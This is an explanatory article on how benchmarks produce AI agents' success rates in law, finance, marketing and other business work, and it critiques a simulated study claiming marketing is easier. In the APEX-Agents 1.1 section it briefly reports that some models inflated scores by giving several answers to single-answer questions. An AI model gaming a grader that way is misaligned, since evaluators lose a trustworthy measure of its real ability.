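# Testing AI agents across business domains: why success rates differ and how evaluations should be built

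## How an agent's success rate in a business domain is produced

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as files, a browser or code. Unlike a chatbot, which simply answers a question, an agent reconciling a company's accounts has to list the files, open a spreadsheet, run a calculation, find that a figure is missing and look for it in somebody's email before it can report anything. Companies now give agents work like this in law, finance, marketing and other business domains, and want to know how often the agents do it correctly.

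A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the actions the text calls for, feeds the results back to the model and keeps track of what has happened. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of results from 30 agent tests, defines an agent as the pair of model and scaffold, because the same model can score very differently in another scaffold. A question like "how good is Claude at legal work?" can therefore be answered only for a specific harness.

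A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grading method, used to compare agents on the same work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 tasks collected from investment bankers, management consultants and lawyers, 160 for each profession. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. People often quote this rate by domain, saying, for example, that agents do better in marketing than in law and finance. The rate reflects more than the agent and the domain, because it is produced in five stages: someone samples tasks, sets up an environment, lets the agent work, has a grader score the result, and applies a pass rule that turns the score into success or failure.

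Two invented tasks illustrate each stage. In the first, a contract review, a supplier has sent a software company a 20-page services agreement. The company's written policy has 12 rules. For example, the supplier may not cap its liability below one year's fees, and the company must have at least 45 days to pay. The agent must say whether the contract complies with each rule and propose new wording where it does not. In the second, a campaign plan, a manufacturer is about to launch a small dishwasher for people in rented flats. The agent must choose an audience and channels, divide a budget of $200,000, draw up a schedule and come up with a central idea.

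### Sampling the tasks

Most contracts that reach the software company are probably close to a standard form. The agent would look strong on a benchmark of those and weak on a benchmark of the contracts the lawyers argued over for a week. Campaign planning tasks could vary just as much, from full plans to single steps such as picking three channels from a list of ten.

An agent's overall success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks in the test. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,000 real requests on an advertising platform, kept 225 and sorted them into three levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 96.8 percent of the simplest requests correctly, 82.9 percent of the middle ones and 61.4 percent of the hardest, for an overall rate of 76.9 percent. Only 31 of the 225 tasks came from the simplest level, because the researchers did not want easy requests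 to dominate, as they do in live traffic. If 70 percent of the tasks had come from the simplest level, 20 percent from the middle and 10 percent from the hardest, the same agent, with the same success rate at each level, would have scored about 90 percent overall.

Some designers deliberately choose difficult tasks. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, started with 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored high. They kept the simulated companies with the hardest tasks, which left 160 tasks. This is a sensible way to tell strong models apart, but the resulting percentages measure success on hard accounting tasks, and reading them as the success rate for accounting as a whole would be too pessimistic.

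### Setting up the environment

The environment is everything the agent can see and act on during a task: files, applications, other people (usually simulated) and the rules that apply. For the contract review, the designer could supply only the contract and the current policy, or could put them in a folder with 150 other documents, including last year's policy, which has a different payment term. The second version is closer to office life, and it makes it possible for the agent to apply the old policy by mistake. For the campaign plan, web search might matter more, because without it the agent cannot look up what rival dishwashers cost unless someone has put the prices in the folder.

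Existing benchmarks differ on these points. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared several of them in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*. In GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, agents receive only the information they need and can use the web. In APEX-Agents, they have no web access and must search through a lot of irrelevant material, with an average of 166 files per simulated project. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that models did worse when the prompt gave them less context.

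*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) calls this dimension "work openness". It runs from tasks where the request specifies all the relevant objects and rules to tasks where the agent must discover them. The term is easy to confuse with open-ended work, which has many acceptable results. A contract review that requires searching a messy folder is high in openness even if only one set of findings is correct.

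### Letting the agent work

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the same agent may catch the liability cap in one trial and miss it in the next. The tester decides how many trials to run and limits the time, money or steps each may use. A tight step limit could stop the contract review at page 12. The agent might still finish the campaign plan within that limit, since it can write the whole plan from a one-page brief without opening much else.

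Benchek and colleagues varied the spending limit per task and found that it had a large effect on scores. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8 percent of the grading criteria on average with $1 per task and 55.2 percent with $50. Muse Spark 1.1, which is cheaper to run, met 47.2 percent with $1 and gained only 4.7 points with $50. Muse Spark therefore scored four times as high as Fable at the low limit but slightly lower at the high limit.

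Testers also have to decide what to do with a run that never finishes. Vidgen and colleagues counted any run of more than 250 steps as a failure. For one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, 29.8 percent of runs exceeded that limit. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, discarded runs that timed out or crashed and repeated them until one finished cleanly. An agent prone to getting stuck would score much higher under the second policy.

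Changing the harness changes the agent. *Harness-Bench* (2026) isolates the harness's effect by running several harnesses on identical tasks and starting environments.

### Grading the result

The grader may be a program, a human expert or an LLM judge (a language model that scores the work). Graders often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good result. For the contract review, a lawyer can prepare an answer key in advance, stating that the contract breaks rules 3, 7 and 11 and complies with the rest. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports a similar test, in which an agent judged non-disclosure agreements against each policy in a playbook and the testers compared its verdicts with the correct labels. The success rate will be higher if the designer chooses to grade only the verdicts than if the replacement wording is graded as well.

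Nobody can write such a key for the campaign plan. A designer might use a rubric of simple factual checks (the budget adds up to $200,000, the schedule ends after the launch date), and a capable agent will pass nearly all of them. A much harder test would be to have marketing professionals compare the plan, without knowing who wrote it, with one by an experienced planner. Rubrics also vary widely in length, even within a domain. An investment banking task averages about 150 criteria in *BankerToolBench* (2026) and about three in APEX-Agents.

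Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42 to 95 percent after a researcher found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". Some of the increase came from a change to the agent, since the second run also used a less restrictive scaffold.

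Errors and disagreements in grading probably affect work like the campaign plan more. The LLM judge that Benchek and colleagues used for accounting matched the majority of three experts on 97.1 percent of criteria. In GDPval, where experts choose between whole pieces of work, two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. The first figure measures agreement on yes-or-no facts and the second measures agreement on overall preferences, but grading the contract review with a key differs from grading the campaign plan by comparison in the same way.

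### Applying the pass rule

A scoring rule must convert the grader's marks into success or failure. Krsteski and colleagues distinguish direct scoring, where a single check decides the result, from all-pass scoring, where every check must succeed, and threshold scoring, where the combined marks must reach a given level.

If the agent gets 11 of the 12 rules right in the contract review but misses the liability cap, it fails under all-pass scoring but passes an 85 percent threshold with a score of 92 percent. If the campaign plan meets 10 of 12 criteria, or 83 percent, it fails at that threshold but would pass at 80 percent. Designers can add further conditions. In *EverydayBench*, a task passes at 85 percent only if no part of the rubric scores below 3, so one very bad part is enough to fail the task. In *Harness-Bench*, a prohibited action, such as disclosing sensitive data, sets the entire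 score to zero.

On legal tasks, the success rate can depend heavily on how many criteria an agent must meet to succeed. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has published a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks with over 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task. Krsteski and colleagues ran five agents on 1,000 such tasks. The agents met every criterion in 0.17 percent of trials and at least half of the criteria in 30 percent.

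### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Published results mostly use one of four measures, and all of them are percentages.

| Measure | Definition | What 50 percent means |
|---|---|---|
| Full-pass rate | Share of tasks on which the result meets every required criterion | Half the results are complete |
| Mean score | Average share of criteria or points earned per task, with partial credit | The average result earns half the credit; possibly none is complete |
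| Win rate | Share of comparisons in which judges prefer the agent's result to a human's or another model's | Judges prefer the agent's result half the time |
| Pass@1 | Share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds, under whatever pass rule applies | One attempt is enough on half the tasks |

Which of two agents is better can depend on the measure. For example, two agents might each do ten contract reviews, with ten criteria per review. Agent A meets nine criteria in every review, so its mean score is 90 percent but its full-pass rate is zero. Agent B meets all ten criteria in five reviews and none in the others, so it gets 50 percent on both measures. Neither measure can be calculated from the other without the marks for each task.

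The full-pass rate also depends on how many criteria the rubric has. APEX-Agents averages about four criteria per task and APEX-Accounting about 14. If an agent had a 90 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, it would complete 66 percent of tasks with four criteria (0.9⁴) and 23 percent of tasks with 14 (0.9¹⁴). Real criteria are not independent, so the true gap will differ.

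A win rate depends on the opponent. The same campaign plan might beat a junior planner's but lose to a senior planner's. It also depends on how ties are counted. Brand and Burnham report that the best GDPval result in February 2026 was 74 percent, made up of 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties.

Pass@1 specifies only the number of attempts, so it has to be combined with one of the other definitions of success. Vidgen and colleagues count an attempt as successful if it meets every criterion, which makes their pass@1 a full-pass rate, while Hu and colleagues count it as successful if the final answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. On the same APEX-Accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 had a mean score of 56.4 percent, a pass@1 of 9.5 percent, a pass@8 of 20.1 percent and a pass^8 of 1.9 percent.

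### Three meanings of "structured"

Explanations of why success rates differ between domains often use the word "structured", which can mean three things. The inputs may have a fixed form, such as a table in which every row has a date, an amount and an account. Rules may determine the answer, as tax law determines the tax on a given income. Or someone may be able to check the result and reach a verdict that others would accept.

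In software, a result can be easy to check even when no rule determines a single answer, because many different programs can pass the same set of tests.

The contract review is a mixed case. The policy largely fixes the answer, but the inputs are 20 pages of prose, and the liability cap may depend on how the contract defines "fees" on another page. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that one clause breaks a rule, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that the agent missed nothing. The work is therefore easier to check in a benchmark, where a lawyer has already done that reading, than in the office, where usually nobody has.

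Even a bookkeeping task with fixed-form ledgers and rules that determine the answer can depend on a paragraph of prose. In an example that Benchek and colleagues describe, a law firm had booked $23,500 of fees for outside attorneys as an expense when it should have recorded them as an asset. The correct treatment was set out in an addendum to an agreement. The agent never opened the addendum. It read the ledgers, found that the balances matched, and reported that they needed no correction.

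Marketing includes both highly structured and highly open-ended tasks. One request in AD-Bench, "Compute the week-over-week cost growth rate", has a single right answer that can be calculated from a platform's records. The marketing tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) include finding a campaign's click-through rate and creating a new campaign for the most engaged customers, and the results are checked automatically. These tasks are fully structured apart from the wording of the request. In contrast, *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) asked 16 models to think up a campaign idea for a brand in under 50 words. A program can check the word count, but the study relied on the preferences of 678 advertising and marketing professionals to assess the quality of the ideas. Three setups with LLM judges agreed only weakly with those preferences.

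An agent's success rate in "marketing" depends on how much of the sample is analytics and how much is creative work. Legal work is also varied. The 160 legal tasks of Vidgen and colleagues include 47 legal research tasks, 30 contract reviews and six tasks of drafting court motions.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 percent of law tasks and 60 percent of marketing tasks. It may be worse at legal work. Or the designers may have picked harder contracts, hidden the policy among old files, set a step limit that only tasks with long documents reach, graded one domain with an answer key and the other by personal judgment, or required a perfect score in one and 80 percent in the other. We can't tell from the two rates alone which of the five stages caused the difference.

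## The simulated study behind the claim that marketing is easier than law and finance

People who repeat the claim that agents do better in marketing than in law and finance often explain it by saying that legal and financial work is structured and full of rules, while marketing is creative. Both the claim and the explanation come from a white paper that Waseem AlShikh and colleagues at the company Writer published in November 2025. Writer sells businesses a platform for building and supervising agents, and AlShikh is its co-founder and chief technology officer, according to Writer's *Newsroom*.

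The percentages in the white paper come from a simulation in which no agent attempted any task. A program generated the outcomes using difficulty settings that the authors chose for each domain, and those settings produced the gap between marketing and law.

### What the authors propose and report

AlShikh and colleagues wrote the white paper mainly to propose eleven new measures meant to work in any domain. They argue that companies can learn little from technical measures such as response time about whether an agent did its job.

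| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Goal Completion Rate | Share of tasks that meet success criteria fixed in advance |
| Autonomy Index | One minus the number of human interventions per step |
| Decision Turnaround Time | Time from assignment to final output, without waiting for humans |
| Cognitive Efficiency Score | Text processed plus a charge for each tool call, per successful task |
| Tool Dexterity Index | Average score for tool choices: +1 for the best tool, −1 for a wrong one, −0.5 for ignoring a better one |
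| Multi-Step Task Resilience | Share of multi-step tasks in which the agent hit a problem, corrected itself and succeeded |
| Chain Robustness Score | Share of chains of three or more steps with every step correct |
| Adaptability Delta | Gain in completion rate after the agent sees a few examples |
| Outcome Alignment Score | Experts' rating of the output, from 1 to 10 |
| Collaboration Quality Index | Users' rating of working with the agent, from 1 to 5 |
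| Business Impact Efficiency | Money value of the result divided by operating cost |

These definitions don't depend on the simulation, so other researchers can use them without accepting its results. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, includes the formula for the Tool Dexterity Index. Some of the measures need more work. For example, an agent that never runs into a problem scores zero on Multi-Step Task Resilience, because only tasks in which it hits a problem and recovers count in its favour.

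To demonstrate the measures, AlShikh and colleagues simulated four agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, a chain-of-thought agent reasons at length before it answers, a tool-augmented agent relies mainly on tools, and a hybrid agent combines these approaches. Each design received 750 simulated tasks, for a total of 3,000 outcomes: 200 tasks per design in healthcare, 150 in finance, 100 in marketing, 120 in law and 180 in customer service. The table shows the completion rates in percent, with a simple average over the four designs.

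| Design | Healthcare | Finance | Marketing | Legal | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 78.0 | 76.7 | 87.0 | 73.3 | 82.8 |
| Chain-of-thought | 84.0 | 70.0 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Tool-augmented | 82.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| Hybrid | 88.0 | 84.0 | 93.0 | 87.5 | 92.2 |
| Average | 83.0 | 79.0 | 89.3 | 80.2 | 87.8 |

The study concludes that finance and law, being "highly structured and rule-based," were harder for all agents than the more creative domain of marketing.

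### How a program can produce a gap between domains

According to the appendix, the simulation gives each agent design a baseline for each measure. For the ReAct agent, the baseline completion rate has a mean of 82 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. "Domain difficulty modifiers" then make some domains harder than others.

Suppose the baseline is 82 percent and the modifiers take away 8 points in law and add 8 in marketing. For each legal task, the program draws a random number and records a success with a probability of 74 percent. For each marketing task, the probability is 90 percent. After a few hundred draws, the recorded rates will be close to 74 and 90. If the authors had swapped the two modifiers, the same program would have "found" that agents are better at law than at marketing. (The numbers here are only an illustration, and the actual program may combine baselines and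 modifiers differently.)

There is even less evidence for the explanation of the gap than for the gap itself. A modifier is a number attached to the name of a domain. The simulated agents had no contracts to read or ledgers to reconcile, so the simulation cannot show that rules or structure caused them difficulty.

Other measures are consistent with the completion rates. For example, all four designs are slowest in law and fastest in marketing. This would be some independent evidence that the legal tasks were harder if the agents were real, but in a simulation the difference in speed probably reflects another parameter setting.

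The human judgments are simulated too, as the paper states in its limitations section. The appendix describes a careful procedure in which three experts rate each output and graders do not know which agent produced it, so a reader who starts there could easily think that people had rated the outputs.

### Recovering the domain settings from the adaptability table

The clearest sign of the domain settings is in a different table, on how much each design improves after seeing examples. "Zero-shot" means that the agent starts work in a domain without any examples, and "few-shot" means that it first sees three to five. These are the zero-shot completion rates in percent:

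| Design | Healthcare | Finance | Marketing | Legal | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 62 | 58 | 70 | 54 | 66 |
| Chain-of-thought | 66 | 62 | 74 | 58 | 70 |
| Tool-augmented | 67 | 63 | 75 | 59 | 71 |
| Hybrid | 71 | 67 | 79 | 63 | 75 |
| Difference from healthcare, every design | – | −4 | +8 | −8 | +4 |

The differences between domains are identical for all four designs, which would not happen in real tests. According to the appendix, each rate comes from 50 tasks. With so few tasks, chance alone would typically move the difference between two domains by about 9 points, even if the designs had the same strengths and weaknesses. Here the difference doesn't change in any of the 16 comparisons.

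Some of the rates are also impossible with 50 tasks. If every task counts as either a success or a failure, each one is worth 2 percentage points, so every rate must be an even number. The tool-augmented agent's 67 percent in healthcare would require 33.5 successes. All ten zero-shot rates for the tool-augmented and hybrid designs are odd and have the same problem.

The few-shot rates also follow a formula. Examples add exactly 22 points for the ReAct agent in every domain, 24 for the chain-of-thought agent and 17 for the tool-augmented agent. The hybrid agent gains 27 points in healthcare, finance and law, but only 25 in customer service and 21 in marketing. Its rates without examples in those two domains are 75 and 79 percent, so adding 27 points would put them above 100 percent. The table gives 100 percent for both. The average gain given in the text for the hybrid agent is 27 points,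 but the five gains in the table average 25.4.

The main results are noisier and don't match these offsets exactly. Compared with healthcare, the average completion rate is 4 points lower in finance, 5 points higher in customer service and 6 points higher in marketing, all fairly close to the offsets. In law it is only 3 points lower, while the offset is 8 points lower. Random draws could explain some of that difference, or the authors may have used different modifiers for the two datasets.

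### Conclusions that the simulated data do not support

Even taken at face value, the simulated numbers don't fully support the paper's conclusion that law and finance were the most challenging domains for all agents. The tool-augmented agent completes 85.3 percent of its finance tasks but only 82 percent of its healthcare tasks, and the hybrid agent does just half a point worse in law than in healthcare. However, every design does worse in finance and law than in marketing.

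The paper also states that the hybrid agent consistently delivers the most value per dollar. But in its table, the tool-augmented agent scores higher in healthcare (35.66 against 35.36) and finance (44.78 against 41.15).

These value figures follow largely from assumptions. In marketing, the increase in the conversion rate (for example, the share of potential customers who buy) is exactly 0.12 times the completion rate for each of the four designs. The authors value each percentage point of increase at $800. In law, they count the hours saved on document review and value each at $150. On these assumptions, a dollar of operating cost returns between $38 and $47 in marketing and between $12 and $15 in law. A company that pays its lawyers $600 an hour would get a very different comparison.

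AlShikh and colleagues also report that the four designs differ significantly in completion rate, but their F statistic of 18.73 does not match the rates in their main table. F compares the variation between the designs with the variation within each design. The reported degrees of freedom imply 20 data points, which fits the 20 completion rates in the table, but those rates give an F of about 2.8, below the roughly 3.2 needed for significance at the usual 5 percent level. A correct calculation would not make the finding much more useful, since a significance test on generated data can only detect differences that the program put there.

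### What the authors get right

AlShikh and colleagues disclose the simulation in the abstract, and the first limitation they list is that the study uses "synthetic data generated from parameterized distributions". They call validation with actual agents and human evaluators essential. They also note that their cost model is simplified and propose an open set of benchmark tasks for each domain. Anyone who quotes the domain gap as a fact about agents is ignoring these warnings, but the results section makes that mistake easy because it describes how the agents "performed" as if someone had observed them.

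Simulated data can be useful for checking whether the formulas for a set of measures run, whether two measures nearly duplicate each other under given assumptions, and whether a score behaves strangely at the extremes. For example, the hybrid agent's capped gains show that Adaptability Delta penalises an agent that was already doing well before it saw any examples.

The paper also recommends testing agents in environments that represent their intended use. This is sensible, but the paper bases it on the simulated differences between domains, which can't support it. Real tests provide better reasons. In GDPval, for example, models did worse when the prompt gave less context, so a company whose requests usually leave out context should test agents on requests like that.

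### What evidence would test the claim

Testing the claim requires real agents, and existing results already give reasons to distrust the simulated numbers. Customer service has the second-highest average in the simulation, but customer support was the lowest-scoring domain for all 16 systems in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. VentureBeat reported that in a study by the freelancing marketplace Upwork, Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone completed 17 percent of sales and marketing jobs. The simulated average for marketing was 89 percent. Differences between the tasks could explain much of these discrepancies, so the results don't settle whether marketing is easier than law.

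To test whether task structure causes a performance gap between law and marketing, a study could give the same agents structured and open-ended tasks in both domains. In law, an agent could check a contract against a written policy and also advise on how to negotiate with the supplier. In marketing, it could calculate the growth in advertising costs and also write a campaign plan. Simply comparing a set of legal tasks with a set of marketing tasks could show a gap, but not that structure caused it, because the two sets would differ in many other ways.

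If structure makes work harder for agents, they should do worse on the structured tasks in both domains. If they do worse on legal tasks whether or not the tasks are structured, the cause is probably something else about law, such as longer documents. If they do better on the structured tasks in both domains, AlShikh and colleagues' explanation is wrong, even if law is harder overall.

The harness, time limits and spending limits would have to be the same for every task. Grading is harder, because only the contract check can have an answer key. One partial solution is to have professionals do the same tasks and graders mark their work and the agent's by the same rules, without knowing which is which. If lawyers complete 95 percent of the contract checks and marketers only 60 percent of the campaign plans, an agent that scores 60 percent on both is far behind the lawyers and level with the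 marketers.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) already compares different kinds of work within a single domain. It reports how 24 agents did on 48 financial modelling tasks, with separate scores for mechanical items and items that required judgment. Every agent passed a larger share of the mechanical items, by a median of 26 points. Pass rates ranged from 61 to 93 percent on mechanical items and from 21 to 78 percent on judgment items. If mechanical items are the more structured ones, as seems likely, this is the opposite of what the white paper's explanation predicts.

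## What tests of real agents find across business domains

Several research groups have tested real agents on work from more than one business domain, and structured work was not consistently harder. In one benchmark, investment banking ranks first or last among three professions depending on the date and the measure. None of the benchmarks scores marketing separately, so their results cannot confirm that marketing is easier than law and finance.

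### Three professions under the same conditions

APEX-Agents offers the cleanest comparison, because every agent did 160 tasks in each of three professions with the same basic tools, and the same LLM judge graded the work. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and grade tasks for AI developers, had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers act out projects for five to ten days. In one project, consultants helped a wellness company plan its expansion abroad. They exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, while another expert played the customer. The agents later worked with the teams' files and messages.

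Brand and Burnham describe a task from each profession. In the banking task, the agent must calculate the present value of payments to shareholders if a company converts to a real estate investment trust. In the legal task, it must determine whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. In the consulting task, it must identify which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme. The judge marks every criterion as met or not met, so even the consulting tasks have largely fixed answers.

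Vidgen and colleagues published these full-pass rates, in percent, in January 2026. The last row is a simple average over the eight models.

| Model | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3 | 22.7 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5 | 27.3 | 12.3 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8 | 12.4 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4 | 17.0 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
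| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| Average | 17.8 | 12.3 | 17.1 |

Consulting was the hardest of the three professions for five of the eight models and the easiest for none. It should have been the easiest if fixed rules made work harder for agents. The best scores were fairly close, though, at 27.3 percent in banking, 25.9 percent in law and 22.7 percent in consulting.

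The order may partly reflect how the tasks are built. Many banking tasks ask for a single number, such as a price-earnings ratio to two decimal places, so banking tasks average only 2.9 criteria, against 4.6 in law and 4.7 in consulting. An agent that must meet every criterion is more likely to pass when there are fewer of them. The length of the work doesn't explain the order. Experts estimated that the average task would take a professional 1.4 hours in banking, 1.7 in consulting and 2.4 in law, yet seven of the eight models did better in law than in consulting.

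### How banking went from first to last

By early September 2026, banking had dropped to last place. The best scores in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* were 67.9 percent in law and 67.3 percent in consulting, both by GPT-6 Astra, and 55.7 percent in banking, by Claude Fable 5.1.

These are mean scores, whereas the January figures are full-pass rates, and the switch could have reversed the order even if the agents had stayed the same. Suppose an agent gets 60 percent of single-number banking tasks right. Its full-pass rate and mean score are both 60 percent, because a task with one criterion allows no partial credit. On consulting tasks with five criteria, suppose the agent meets each criterion 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Consulting then has a higher mean score than banking, at 80 percent, but a lower full-pass rate, at 33 percent.

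Mercor then revised the benchmark. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version, released on 8 September, which has a revised set of 80 tasks per profession. Some models had learned to raise their scores by giving several answers to a question that had only one, and the new judge gives these answers no credit. The researchers also added missing details to the files so that each task has one answer that a careful agent can find. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest full-pass rate on the new version, at 68.6 percent for the three professions combined.

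Another page from the same month puts the banking result in doubt. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* gives a top mean score of 77.1 percent, by Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is 21 points above the best banking score on the other page. Claude Fable 5 scored 69.3 percent on this page and 53.2 percent on the other, probably because the tasks were revised, although the harness or the model's settings may also differ. This 16-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between banking and law.

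Newer scores exist only for the three professions combined. In late November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 84.2 percent. At about the same time, Qwen4 Max had the highest full-pass rate, 59.1 percent, in the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The two leaderboards use different software to run the models.

### Business and law compared with other fields

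*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark led by the University of California, Berkeley, covers a much wider range of work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked professionals to submit projects they had already completed, typically over days or weeks, and turned them into 1,490 tasks in 13 domains. The agent works on a virtual computer with the software the job requires and saves its finished files in a folder.

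For about 93 percent of the task types, code does the grading by comparing those files with a reference. Most tasks combine a precondition with a quality score. In a manufacturing task, for example, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool and scores zero if the tool would collide with something, however closely the finished shape would have matched the reference.

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best full-pass rate in mid-2026, at 24.0 percent. Claude Fable 5 reached 22.0 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. For individual domains, Sun and colleagues report mean scores, averaged over several harnesses. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at about 55 to 85 percent, followed by business and legal work, at about 50 to 55 percent. They scored lowest in education, below 25 percent.

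This order does not fit well with the idea that rules and structure hold agents back. Computational mathematics is highly rule-governed but ranks near the top, and legal work scores about the same as business work. Sun and colleagues suggest that the order partly reflects training, since models get far more practice with tools in fields close to programming than in specialised professions. They did not test this explanation, which fits the high score for computational mathematics better than the one for agriculture.

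The results are weak evidence about open-ended work, because the benchmark excludes most of it. The researchers would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, since there is nothing to check the result against. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters. The education tasks went through the same filter, so their low scores don't show that agents struggle when many answers are acceptable. The scores also come from a small sample. The researchers have publicly released 150 tasks, about a dozen per domain on average.

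Individual tasks in finance and law can still be extremely difficult. The hardest of the benchmark's three levels includes extracting figures from the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This work is highly structured, with a reference value for every field. Yet no combination of model and harness passed more than one of the level's 38 tasks (2.6 percent). Because the level is meant to hold tasks that agents fail, this result shows that structured tasks can be very hard but not how often they are.

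### Financial data in office documents

The best support for the claim comes from *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a smaller Chinese benchmark of 100 tasks based on real office requests, such as reformatting a report, filling in a payroll sheet or rearranging slides. The average task takes a junior worker 2.3 hours. The researchers, who work at Baidu, tested five Chinese models in July 2026.

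A program grades each file in two steps. It first checks whether the file opens, has the right format and remains editable, and gives a zero if any check fails. It then adds points for each requirement the agent met and subtracts points for damage, such as a broken layout, though the score can't fall below zero. If a payroll task is worth 20 points and an agent earns 14 but loses 5 for overwriting a column, it scores 9 out of 20, or 45 percent.

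The best model overall, GLM-5.2, scored 17.9 percent. Most of the models did particularly badly on financial data, which includes payroll calculations, attendance records and company growth rates. All of these have rules and definite answers.

Results on the same 100 tasks also varied with what the agent had to do. Several models did best at adding annotations and extracting information, which usually have clear right answers. They tended to do worse when asked to make a document look better or when the request was only loosely specified. The models also did better with Word and Excel files than with PowerPoint, and on Excel tasks some of them came close to the human score. Financial data may therefore be difficult for reasons mostly unrelated to its structure.

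No model was best in every domain. GLM-5.2 led in engineering and technology, Qwen3.7-Plus in business operations, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in academic papers, although DeepSeek ranked fourth of five overall. A company that chose by overall score could pick a worse agent for its own documents.

These scores also probably understate the quality of the work. People doing the same tasks scored 27.8 percent, even though Zhou and colleagues used the best of at least two human attempts at each task. A senior expert had accepted every human file, yet on 29 of the 100 tasks the best human file scored zero. Either the experts accepted work with serious faults or the program rejects work that an office would use. Comparing agents with people is more informative than looking at the agents' scores alone. GLM-5.2 achieved about two thirds of the human score.

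### Agents' work compared with that of professionals

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts compare the agent's result with a professional's work on the same request instead of using an answer key.

GDPval's comparisons cover 220 public tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times and had three experts grade each result, for nine comparisons per task. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with experts rating 47.6 percent of its work as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026 the top figure was 74 percent, for GPT-5.2 Pro.

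Both figures combine all 44 occupations, from lawyers and financial analysts to nurses and concierges, so they can't show whether agents do better in one occupation than in another. Separate rates would each be based on few tasks, with only five for lawyers.

The best model seems to depend on the type of work. GPT-5 was more accurate and did better on text-only tasks, while Claude did better with PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where appearance matters more. The best model for an occupation that mostly produces slides might therefore differ from the best one for an occupation that mostly produces memos. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the text tasks also come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so the file type may not be the cause of the difference.

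Later scores are not part of the earlier series of expert comparisons. In late November 2026, Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3 percent in its own run of 213 public tasks, and at 75.8 percent in an extended version with 132 new tasks. Artificial Analysis uses the same dataset but publishes Elo ratings, which rank models by their results against each other, as in chess. Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1753 that month, but this rating doesn't measure how often its work would match a professional's.

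The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Brand and Burnham give three examples: a 3D model of earbuds with five product animations, an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments, and pictures of possible interior designs for an apartment. The average project took a freelancer 29 hours and cost the client $600. Evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met that standard on 4 percent of projects.

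In the same month, under a similar rule, the top results were therefore 74 percent for a broad mix of office work and 4 percent for mostly creative work. Anyone who believed that agents do better in creative domains would have expected the opposite. But the creative projects took professionals four times as long, and many required design software that the agents' computers could not run, so the result does not show that agents failed because the projects were creative.

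### How much marketing the tests contain

GDPval has no marketing occupation. Its designers chose the computer-based occupations with the highest total wages in each of nine sectors. Sales managers and two kinds of sales representative are the closest occupations listed on Patwardhan and colleagues' conference poster. The poster also lists editors, producers and film editors, whose skills marketing departments use. Some tasks involve social media posts, but they count towards the score of a different occupation.

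APEX-Agents doesn't include marketing as a profession either, although its consulting projects can overlap with marketing strategy. The plan for the wellness company, for instance, involved studying consumer trends and choosing which countries to enter. *Agents' Last Exam* doesn't report a separate marketing score, so any marketing tasks count toward the score of a broader domain.

The other two benchmarks contain some marketing work. The business operations category of OmegaUse-OfficeVal includes the structured tasks of calculating returns on investment and counting advertising shoots. The Remote Labor Index includes product animations, which a marketing department might order from a freelancer. When it does, someone has already decided what to advertise, to whom and with what budget, and the agent only has to produce the material.

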